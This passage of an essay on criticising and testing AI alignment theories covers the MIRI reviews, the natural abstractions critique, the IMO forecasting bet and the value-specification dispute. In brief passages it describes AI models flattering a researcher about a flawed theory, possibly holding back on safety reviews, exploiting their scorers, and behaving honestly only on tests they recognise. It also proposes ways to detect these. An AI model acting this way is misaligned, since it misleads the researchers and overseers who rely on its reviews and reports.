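| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |

If there is a 50% chance of a blind spot, adding critics cannot raise the probability above about 18%. Reducing the chance of the blind spot would help much more. If it fell to 10%, the original five critics would bring the estimate to 31%.

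Overzealous critics weaken the evidence too. Suppose the five critics share no blind spot, but each would wrongly reject a sound proposal 10% of the time, perhaps because of a failure story with an unnoticed inconsistency. Together they would reject about 41% of sound proposals, and the probability that a surviving proposal is sound would be 28% instead of 40%. A low bar for failure stories makes these mistaken rejections more likely, which is a reason to check the stories as carefully as the algorithms.

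Debate is an example of a shared blind spot. The 2018 proof was correct, so readers who accepted its assumption of unlimited debaters would have found no error however often they checked it. The people who exposed the problem had to argue under ordinary human limits, so they could not rely on that assumption.

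## Getting criticism from people outside the framework

Critics trained in another field are less likely to share a blind spot like the one in the 2018 argument for debate, but they have to learn a framework before they can find its weak points. Gillen and Harwood worked on the resampling proof for about 20 hours before they ran into trouble. In 2016, Daniel Dewey of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

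People who already like a framework are more willing to spend time studying it. Suppose 20 out of 100 capable readers like it at first sight, and 10 of them study it properly, but only 4 of the other 80 do. The framework then has 10 sympathetic experts and 4 unsympathetic ones, so a poll of experts would find 71% in favour, although 80% of capable readers were unimpressed at first. Those unimpressed readers may have been wrong, but most of them never learned enough to make an objection that the experts would take seriously.

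### Paying outsiders to read

A funder can weaken this filter by paying people to read work they would not have chosen. Open Philanthropy tried this when it considered a grant to MIRI. It asked for MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI sent five. Four were about uncertainty over logical facts, the problem logical induction addresses. The fifth was about how a program could trust proofs about programs like itself.

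The reviewers were four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two of the academics read each paper. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the two groups answered different questions. The academics had to say whether the argument was sound and new, how long someone else would need to get the same results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers had to say whether the problem was a real obstacle to safe AI and how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant. The academics could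 therefore judge the mathematics without a view on AI risk.

An academic reviewer found gaps in the main proof of a MIRI paper about learning from results that arrive after longer and longer delays. One step took a bound that holds for a number fixed in advance and applied it to a number that depends on chance. Such a bound may not carry over, just as the tiny chance that a particular lottery ticket will win doesn't apply to whichever ticket won. The reviewer thought the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort, and also said the paper misdescribed earlier work, some of which already allowed for unbounded delays.

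Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI added clarifications to the paper. The reviewer had also made a mistake, asking why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasts of several predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to defeat this method. In this example, a fair coin decides each long run of results, and by the end of a run the method assigns a probability near 1 to whichever side came up.

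The academics disagreed about how hard the work was. For the paper on delayed results, one thought an expert could reproduce the main results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. With so few reviewers per paper, a funder can't tell how much of a difference like this comes from the reviewers.

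The advisers mostly doubted the work's relevance. One expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, in which case limits on what a theorem prover can prove about itself might never matter. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work either. Another adviser noted that the guarantees in one paper concern what a system eventually believes, and allow it to be certain of something false until then. Reviewing these papers could not settle the two questions that Soares thought were behind the disagreement: how hard it is to align a very capable system without understanding its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

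Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research. It compared MIRI's total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the grant partly because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano had thought about these topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic. That could be because long study helps people see the work's value, or because people who see value in it study it for longer.

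MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, their verdict is weak evidence about the work, but a group that had made no progress could offer the same defence. Soares regarded the paper on delayed results and another on consistent probabilities as a single result. Each achieved one desirable property by brute force, and the surprise was that the two methods did not combine. He complained that a reviewer assigned only one of the papers was unlikely to notice this.

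Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which changed the funder's view. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, based on most of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a firmer case that the research might be extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since funded other groups.

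One enthusiastic expert is good evidence only if the funder did not have to ask many experts to find one. If a sound but unremarkable result delights one expert in ten, someone who asks ten experts has a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. On the other hand, the new review was the first to cover logical induction, MIRI's strongest result, which no outside academic had reviewed in 2016.

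### Restating a theory before criticising it

Hired reviewers had to work out for themselves what MIRI was claiming. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner did this more thoroughly for Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the wider theory behind natural latents. Most of their long essay, *Natural Abstractions*, restates his views. They checked their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft.

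They first separated two claims that people often treated as one. The first is that many kinds of mind learn similar concepts, and the second is that a particular mathematics of redundant information describes those concepts. A reader could accept the first and reject the second. They then divided these into nine smaller claims, some of which Wentworth had rarely spelled out. For example, the theory requires natural concepts to be roughly discrete. A mind might track a gear's speed or its temperature, but not an arbitrary mixture such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature.

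Once the claims were listed, they could see which ones the theorems supported. No theorem showed that different minds learn the same concepts. None showed that concepts are discrete, because the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once without dividing it up. The theorems also didn't show that the information relevant far away fits into a small summary, although Wentworth had called a claim to that effect "basically proven".

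Another gap was between infinite limits and ordinary distances. Under Wentworth's "telephone theorem", information passed along a chain, as in the children's game, is either perfectly preserved or completely lost in the long run. Suppose each player passes on a yes or no and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The message eventually disappears, as the theorem implies, but it is still right 91% of the time after 10 players and 57% after 100. Most concepts people use are about things at moderate distances, like a gear across the room, and the theorem does not describe those.

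The theory also ignored how minds store information. Suppose one mind stores a scrambled version of what another mind knows, and nobody can unscramble it in a reasonable time. Information theory treats the two as knowing the same thing, but people could not use one to understand the other. The results also depended on how one describes a system. If two particles tend to be on the same side of a room, the position of either gives information about the other's. If physicists instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, there may be no redundant information left.

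The conversations also revealed errors that readers of Wentworth's posts might not have known about. He told the reviewers that one hoped-for proof had failed and that he now thought the claim itself had an 80% chance of being false. Another theorem had an incorrect proof sketch. Wentworth had written that he would ignore some subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up. Lang and Chan wrote the first full proofs of two of the main theorems about a year and a half after the theorems appeared.

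Wentworth accepted much of the criticism. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he wrote "basically proven", and that he was already working on finite distances and on how minds represent concepts. He rejected the objection about descriptions, arguing that physical influences are local and that this gives the universe a strongly preferred division into parts. One reviewer replied that the centre of mass of many particles is a perfectly reasonable description but is not local.

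Wentworth and the reviewers also disagreed about precision. Wentworth preferred to formalise an idea only once he knew how to do it properly, and thought academia rewards easily defended work more than is good for finding the truth. The reviewers argued that a single counterexample can refute a precise claim, while a critic of a vague one has to refute every version of it. Gillen and Harwood's later refutation supports the reviewers, since it was possible only because the resampling theorem made an exact claim. But Wentworth is right, and the reviewers agreed, that a careful proof about the wrong setting is wasted effort.

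His reply on the need for a theory of abstraction was harder to assess. He said people would have to spend a lot of time trying and failing to solve problems in agent foundations before they could see why it was necessary. This may be true, but it means nobody can make a serious objection without first spending that time.

Looking back later, one of the three reviewers still stood by the criticisms but was unsure how useful the essay had been, partly because people were discussing natural abstractions less. This reviewer also regretted not making their overall disagreement clearer, since Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than their own view. Another reader, whose work drew on learning theory, pointed out that if all minds learn the same concepts, the theory should specify which concepts a mind can learn with a realistic amount of data and computation, a point the three reviewers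 had not stressed. This reader then sketched how natural abstractions might look in their own framework.

### Trying to produce new frameworks

Adam Shimi, whose criticism of MIRI drew a strong reaction in 2021, tried to increase the number of independent viewpoints. In 2022 he ran Refine, a programme at the alignment company Conjecture meant to produce researchers with "radically different agendas". He looked for resourceful people who thought in unusual ways and took on five.

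In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) reports that none of the programme's five participants was pursuing ideas radically different from existing approaches. Two were pursuing ideas of their own, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts.

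Shimi blamed the recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so his applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with working alone, and should have started with a brief overview of the field and exercises in finding flaws in existing models. That introduction might have made the participants better critics, but might also have made their ideas more like everyone else's.

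Five people are too few to show that the method fails. If each participant had a 10% chance of developing a new framework, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. A group would need 22 participants to have a 90% chance of producing at least one. Shimi also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to answer the hard question of what to do about alignment. He decided to work on that question himself and planned no second group.

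### Journals and conferences

A refereed journal could routinely provide outside criticism. Much alignment theory appears on online forums, where readers comment quickly but unevenly. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a new journal, notes that all but the most popular work on these forums often lacks expert scrutiny, and that experts generally get no reward for providing it.

Theorists had a few refereed venues by 2025. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) reports in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the conference, which covers the mathematics of alignment, had published nine papers in its first proceedings and was preparing a second issue. The organisers received enough good submissions but found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and reviewing was a heavy burden on people whose main work was elsewhere. The conference met again in August 2026. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence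 (AAAI, 2025) included a special track on alignment at its general conference and called for papers for another in 2026.

Referees for a general AI conference are more likely to question the framework's assumptions than referees for a specialised conference, who probably know the framework already. But the general referees may not have time to understand those assumptions.

The new journal's organisers intend to start with conceptual and theoretical work. *An Alignment Journal* promises to pay reviewers, publish their names, and have them write an abstract of the paper. The abstract should help most, because it will show whether reviewers have misunderstood the main claim. Publishing names gives reviewers credit, but may make them less frank. Few people would sign comments like those of one anonymous academic, who wrote in 2016 that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer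 science sensibilities", and admitted to having read the other papers carelessly.

### AI models as critics

AI models remove much of the work of learning a framework. A model can read a long series of posts in minutes, however unappealing they are. It can also review a draft the same afternoon, faster than any journal can.

In an exchange under Carlsmith's 2025 essay, Wentworth argued that a model's review of a paper is useful only when it finds a problem. If the model names an important idea the paper is missing, the reader can usually check, but if it says the paper looks good, the reader can't check that nothing is missing. Wentworth said he already had this problem when he showed a model a theory with a serious conceptual confusion, and the model flattered him without mentioning it.

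Carlsmith replied that other sciences face the same difficulty. Someone who asks an AI system for a better language model design can test what it suggests, but can't tell whether the system has overlooked a better one. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve this, so Carlsmith asked what would make alignment research harder. A third participant suggested a more modest goal, that a model should raise the considerations it knows about and not be much worse at this than human researchers. Wentworth answered that people were "hoping" for something they couldn't verify, and that intensive trial-and-error training tends to teach models to exploit whatever scores them.

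Carlsmith is right that nobody can verify completeness in other fields either. Human reviewers have the same weakness, as the congratulations on the resampling theorem showed. But an omission may do more harm in alignment. A company that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency, and a competitor may soon show what it missed. If a reviewer overlooks a flaw in an argument that a system is safe, people may find out only when the system fails.

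Carlsmith also set aside models that deliberately withhold what they know, and said these would make things much harder. Such a model might review safety research less carefully than other work without saying so. Research on making AI more capable wouldn't have this problem.

Even a model that isn't holding back can produce plausible but wrong work, like the failed AI proof of the natural latents conjecture. Lean exposed the flaws in that proof, but conceptual arguments have no equivalent of Lean.

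Researchers can measure some of these faults. *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, a grant proposal, suggests testing for flattery by asking a model to rate "my paper" and then to predict a human referee's ratings of it. If the first rating is higher, the model is probably being polite. A similar comparison could help show whether a model holds back on safety research. A researcher could submit the same argument once as alignment research and once as a plain question about mathematics or economics, and compare the objections.

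Someone can test how much to trust a model's clean report by planting flaws in similar arguments and counting how many the model finds. Suppose it finds 12 out of 20 and never objects to a sound argument. If a new argument has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, a clean report lowers that to about 29%. That estimate is optimistic, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about. Until there are better tests, it makes sense to use models to find objections and to give little weight to their approval.

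### Commissioning a review

The critic should begin by restating the main claims in plain words, and the author should correct the restatement until both accept it. Chan and colleagues found most of the gaps they identified by comparing the theorems with such a list. The author should also say which published claims no longer stand and which papers belong together. Knowing how the papers were grouped would have helped the reviewers in 2016.

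Next, whoever commissions the review should settle the questions before anyone has an opinion to defend. Judging by the findings so far, different questions need different reviewers.

| Question | Who can answer it | What such critics found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct, and is the result new? | A specialist in that branch of mathematics | A misused bound and misdescribed earlier work in a MIRI paper |
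| Do the theorems support the claims made for them? | Someone who has restated the claims with the author's help | No theorem showing that natural concepts are discrete |
| Would the result matter for real AI systems? | Someone who builds or studies such systems | Guarantees that allow a system to be certain and wrong for a long time |

People who run experiments can help with the last question because they can say what they would do differently if the theory were true. Rohin Shah discussed how theorists could make their work more useful to them at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. The form should also ask for an overall judgement, such as how promising the work is compared with a named alternative. Without one, a long list of specific criticisms can hide how sceptical the critic is.

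Three critics with different training are usually more useful than ten with the same training, because similar critics may miss the same errors. The funder should choose critics before learning their opinions, report how many it asked, and pay for enough time, which might be 20 hours for a difficult proof and 100 for a whole research agenda.

Finally, both the reviews and the author's reply should be public. In 2016, publishing both let readers see MIRI's faulty proof, the reviewer's mistake about the standard method, and what remained unanswered. Soares left the explanation of why MIRI had chosen these problems for later blog posts, and Open Philanthropy put off publishing the detailed reasoning behind its verdict.

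## Making predictions and scoring them

Reviewing a proof or a research agenda takes a long time, but anyone can see whether a prediction came true, so outsiders can use predictions to judge a framework without learning it first. Predictions also give theorists some of the data that Aaronson's rule calls for, even when the systems they care about do not exist yet.

### Why explaining known facts counts for little

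Suppose a framework has three assumptions that its author can set either way, and each one determines the answer to a yes-or-no question about AI systems. If the author already knows the three answers, they can choose settings that fit them. A worthless framework would fit just as well, so the fit is not evidence for the framework.

Suppose the author keeps those settings and uses them to predict the answers to three new questions. A worthless framework would get all three right by luck one time in eight. If a correct framework would always get them right, three correct predictions multiply the odds that the framework is correct by eight. Someone who had given it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should now give it odds of 8 to 9, or about 47%.

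The date of the evidence matters only because it limits the author's freedom to adjust the theory. General relativity gained a lot of support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, because Einstein had no number he could tune to make it fit. The ten properties that followed from the definition of a logical inductor counted as tests for a similar reason. But most alignment frameworks are partly verbal, so their authors have plenty of room to decide afterwards what the frameworks implied.

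### Whether a deep theory must predict something new

In a 2021 discussion, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether this standard applies to expected utility theory. Yudkowsky relies on the theory, in a broad sense, when he expects very capable AI systems to steer towards outcomes in ways that people can't control. Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory.

Yudkowsky answered that a deep theory's predictions often sound trivial because people have already noticed the facts. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but without evolution, organisms could just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. Expected utility theory also predicts familiar facts: people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. It likewise predicts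 that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Yudkowsky added that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them end up using some other theory without admitting it.

Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory. But people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits, and he called falsifiable predictions "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid this mistake. Evolution mostly explains what people already knew, though biologists have also used it to make new predictions. Ngo found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody can check yet without helping to explain anything people can check now.

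Yudkowsky asked what new prediction had ever come from the notion of probability. Ngo mentioned most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent quantities follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then credit expected utility with every algorithm that uses it, such as rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy and had little to do with what goes on inside an AGI.

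They came closest to their central disagreement when Ngo said that any theory can be made to fit what people already know. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only if someone derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo answered that they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly. If so, advance predictions have a use that Yudkowsky's examples don't replace, because they test the person applying the theory as well as the theory. The doubtful step here is inferring how a trained network will behave from the undisputed fact that people want things.

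Yudkowsky reasonably pointed out that a person lost in a forest has to guess which way is north even without a tested theory of forests. He said that he holds such guesses less confidently than he would hold a law of thermodynamics. He also noted that the best political forecasters do well without any detailed theory. But people trust those forecasters because someone has scored a long list of their predictions.

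In practice, he gave some weight to advance predictions. In a later exchange with Ngo, he counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it".

The 2021 discussion also shows how a sound argument can lead to a bad forecast. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson that AI could improve very fast by redesigning itself. Deep learning then progressed rapidly by using much more computing power, without AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been right about its own subject but that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that the forecast had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and that this assumption turned a correct argument into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky agreed that people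 should state such assumptions.

After the discussion, a commenter made the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. Expected utility theory is partly about not wasting resources, so it should apply to bacteria. The commenter predicted that one can assign a value to every chemical a bacterium uses so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose one reaction turns chemical A and a unit of energy into chemical B, and another turns B back into A. If the cell allows both, B must be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, and A at least as much as B. The energy would then be worth nothing, which is false for a living cell, so the cell should suppress one of the reactions. The prediction is much less obvious for networks of hundreds of reactions.

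The commenter expected exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to be able to respond quickly. The commenter said that biologists who found a wasteful loop should look for a hidden benefit, and that if there was none, it would be "a very big strike" against the theory. Another participant had worried that allowing for hidden benefits made the theory impossible to refute. Looking for one is reasonable if somebody sets a limit on the search, because otherwise the theory's defenders can always say that the benefit hasn't been found yet. Even if the theory succeeded completely in biology, applying it to neural networks would still require assuming that training shapes them the way evolution shaped bacteria.

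### The Olympiad disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried in November 2021 to find a disagreement that events would soon settle, but this was surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. They also looked for near-term events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear-cut example.

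Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI system that existed before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

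Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so this forecast can't be used to compare the two. A bronze or silver medal would not count for either side.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote detailed rules on the page for a betting question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The rules covered most of the ways people could have disputed the result. The system had to solve enough problems within the human time limits, with no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If they announced a result within a week, Christiano would give them the benefit of the doubt about this. He would also accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

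The contest took place in July 2025. OpenAI announced its result on the Saturday after it, and Google did so on the Monday. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the same time limit as the human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that the betting question had resolved yes "with Paul confirming".

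Even this carefully specified forecast had an ambiguous deadline. Yudkowsky originally wrote that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which could include a system built after the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. With Yudkowsky at 16%, the ratio of their probabilities would then be 1.6 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

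### What two to one is worth

Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did. If no other evidence is relevant, someone who had trusted them equally should move to odds of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or 67%. Someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust Christiano twice as much.

Christiano described this as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, since a bit is a factor of two and Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI system had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. The bet was never likely to teach anyone much, because even if Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If one person says 80% and the other 20%, and 80% is the right probability, the first person's expected gain is 1.2 bits, about 24 times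 as much.

A commenter thought even a factor of two was far too much and suggested something like 1.05, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had made the forecast after a few hours of thought about a field he had never worked in. In 2025, he added that his first guesses had been far more extreme, with gold "significantly more than 5 years away", and that he had revised them after looking at the problems and the medal thresholds. He suspected that wanting to stay consistent with those guesses had kept his final figure too low.

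The result also isn't specific to Yudkowsky's framework. One commenter on the 2022 post gave 30% on intuition alone and beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another guessed that most people in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Many of them presumably disagreed with Yudkowsky about alignment.

Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. These updates about speed matter indirectly for alignment because a hard takeoff would leave less time to correct mistakes, but solving Olympiad problems reveals almost nothing about whether a system will pursue what its makers intend. Christiano also wrote that the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, and that he and Yudkowsky were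 optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 result was only an incremental advance, because AI systems could already solve problems of easy to medium difficulty and failed on the one hard problem. Someone following the field in 2025 therefore had good reason not to be surprised in July. This doesn't affect the score of a forecast from 2021, because Christiano and Yudkowsky had to predict the earlier progress too.

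### What MIRI predicted about human values

MIRI's older writing on human values contained no probabilities or dates, and people were still arguing years later about what it had predicted. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 counted against part of it. He separated three things that a developer might want:

- an AI system that understands what people value
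- an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is
- an AI system that cares about what people value

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected capable systems to understand human values, and had always thought getting them to care about those values was a further problem. He argued that MIRI had presented a function for judging outcomes as hard to obtain, whereas anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer roughly as sensible as an average person's.

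The best-known text in the dispute is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which he imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Adding a rule against explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

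In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the story was about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much has to get into a system's goals. Critics have mistaken it for a failed prediction that AI would lack common sense, even though the device in the story is not an AI system and understands nothing. But the story does support Barnett's narrower claim that Yudkowsky thought values were hard to specify.

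The clearest text on MIRI's side is *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 paper. It points out that people don't give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions without sharing them, so its makers must deliberately build it to pursue those intentions. MIRI therefore distinguished understanding from caring eight years before Barnett's essay. The paper also treats learning what people value as an open problem. Barnett quotes Soares's remark, from a paper on value learning, that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

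Barnett's best evidence is a talk Soares gave in 2017, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the system's search for actions to the result of that process. The first of these tasks is close to the one Barnett thinks has become easier.

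The texts show that MIRI expected both tasks to be hard. Whether GPT-4 made the first one easier depends on what the function has to do. If it only has to answer everyday questions as well as an average person, GPT-4 comes close. If it has to keep giving the right answers while a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest, which is Wentworth's requirement for a True Name, GPT-4's answers to everyday questions don't show whether it can. Barnett considered a standard above human judgement unreasonable, and pointed out that the 2007 essay refers only to the judgements that "you would make".

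Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict human judgements, and that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into a system's preferences. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The reply's point was that phoning a stranger also takes very few lines of code, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. A commenter called the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge.

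The participants also disagreed about why caring should be harder than understanding. A defender of MIRI argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a system that misunderstands people will make mistakes elsewhere, but that nothing similar corrects bad values. A critic replied that developers can supply the correction by training on as many examples of good behaviour as they like. The defender answered that a system with some unrelated goal might behave well in training because it believed this served its goal, in which case training would not push the goal to change.

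Both sides made some concessions. Barnett quotes a MIRI researcher who said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good at language before it could match humans at science, and that this changed some of their views. Rob Bensinger wrote that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers train it for. Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for optimism, but the success of deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism, because people can't see how the networks work.

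Much of this dispute would have been unnecessary if the parties had written down probabilities in 2015. Suppose MIRI had given a 25% chance that AI would match ordinary people's moral judgements before it matched human scientists, and a critic had given 75%. GPT-4 would then have been 3-to-1 evidence for the critic on that question. It would have been much weaker evidence about whether AI would care about those judgements, because someone who expects advanced systems to pursue other goals can still expect GPT-4 to behave well.

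A few participants tried to make the dispute more precise. Barnett offered to bet that systems in the near future would distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. A commenter who mostly agreed with MIRI said they would change their mind if developers could make language models impossible to trick into breaking their rules, without separate filters on inputs and outputs. Both proposals specify observable outcomes, but neither gives a date.

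### Track records put together afterwards

When nobody has registered predictions in advance, critics have to search old writing for mistakes. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, listed several of Yudkowsky's mistakes, including his confidence that AI progress would be very sudden, happen in one place and not need much computing power. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe because of his reputation. He mostly did not dispute Yudkowsky's arguments, and he called his own examples "cherry-picked".

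A list of someone's errors doesn't show how well calibrated they are. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence should get about ten wrong. A critic could make this forecaster look unreliable by publishing only those ten, and an admirer could mislead readers in the other direction by publishing only successes. To judge calibration, readers also need to know how many predictions the forecaster made and how confident they were in each.

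One reply to Garfinkel was that people who explore a new subject will have mixed records, while cautious people look better because they rarely say anything new. Another was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this seemed more telling than the list. The first reply is a reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but not to adopt his probabilities. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, someone can be unusually good at finding important ideas without being unusually good at judging how likely they are to be true. The second reply is weak because a change of opinion is not a correct prediction, and the community may have been persuaded by Yudkowsky himself rather than by events.

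Quintin Pope, who works on shard theory, used Yudkowsky's record on machine learning to argue that Yudkowsky has probably misjudged alignment too. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) responds to a podcast in which Yudkowsky compared optimists about alignment to the 1950s researchers who expected to solve much of AI in a summer. Pope replied that many problems in machine learning had turned out easier than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky had doubted that neural networks would work as well as they do, and had not believed that generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, had worked right away. Pope thinks these misjudgments bear on alignment because he expects it to be about as hard as other machine learning research.

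These examples are a reason to trust Yudkowsky's sense of what is difficult less. But there are few of them, and Pope notes that many AI veterans made the same mistake about neural networks. Alignment may still be hard, because if people can make AI more capable with less effort than expected, they may have less time to align it.

Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's remark that if he was wrong, alignment would probably be even harder than he thought. Pope has the better argument, because a 99% estimate of the chance of catastrophe can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by up to 99.

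A reader who summarised Pope's essay noticed that Pope and Yudkowsky were often discussing different systems. Pope argues that current models lack the properties Yudkowsky fears, while Yudkowsky is concerned with more advanced systems that may have them. Pope's one claim connecting the two kinds of system is his prediction that future advances will leave existing alignment methods mostly intact, as past advances have done. People could test this prediction on each new generation of models.

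### How to write a prediction down

Pope's claim is an example of a prediction that people could score. The probabilities in the table are illustrative and don't come from Pope or any of his critics.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Methods that make today's models honest about their work will also work on more capable ones |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Observable result | A named laboratory's first flagship model of 2027, trained with the same methods, lies no more often than its current one on a fixed, unpublished test |
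| Framework's probability | 80% |
| Rival framework's probability | 50% |

Both sides can work out before the test how strongly an unfavourable outcome would count against them. The predicted result would favour the framework by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1, and its absence would favour the rival by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1.

Someone who holds the rival view should supply the last entry. Otherwise the author may attribute to the rival a prediction they never made, which is what Yudkowsky accused his critics of doing. The rival may also unexpectedly make the same prediction as the author. Someone who fears deceptive AI might say 80% too, because a deceptive model would behave honestly on any test it recognised. The result would then provide no evidence about deception. The two sides would need a different observation, such as how the model behaves when it has good evidence that nobody is checking.

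It also helps to name who will judge the result and to say how awkward cases will be handled. In this example, the laboratory might change its training methods or release no flagship model in 2027, and the simplest rule is that either event voids the prediction. Ngo's point about unstated premises also applies here. If the forecast assumes that nothing else will happen first, the author should say so and decide whether the forecast is void or wrong if something does.

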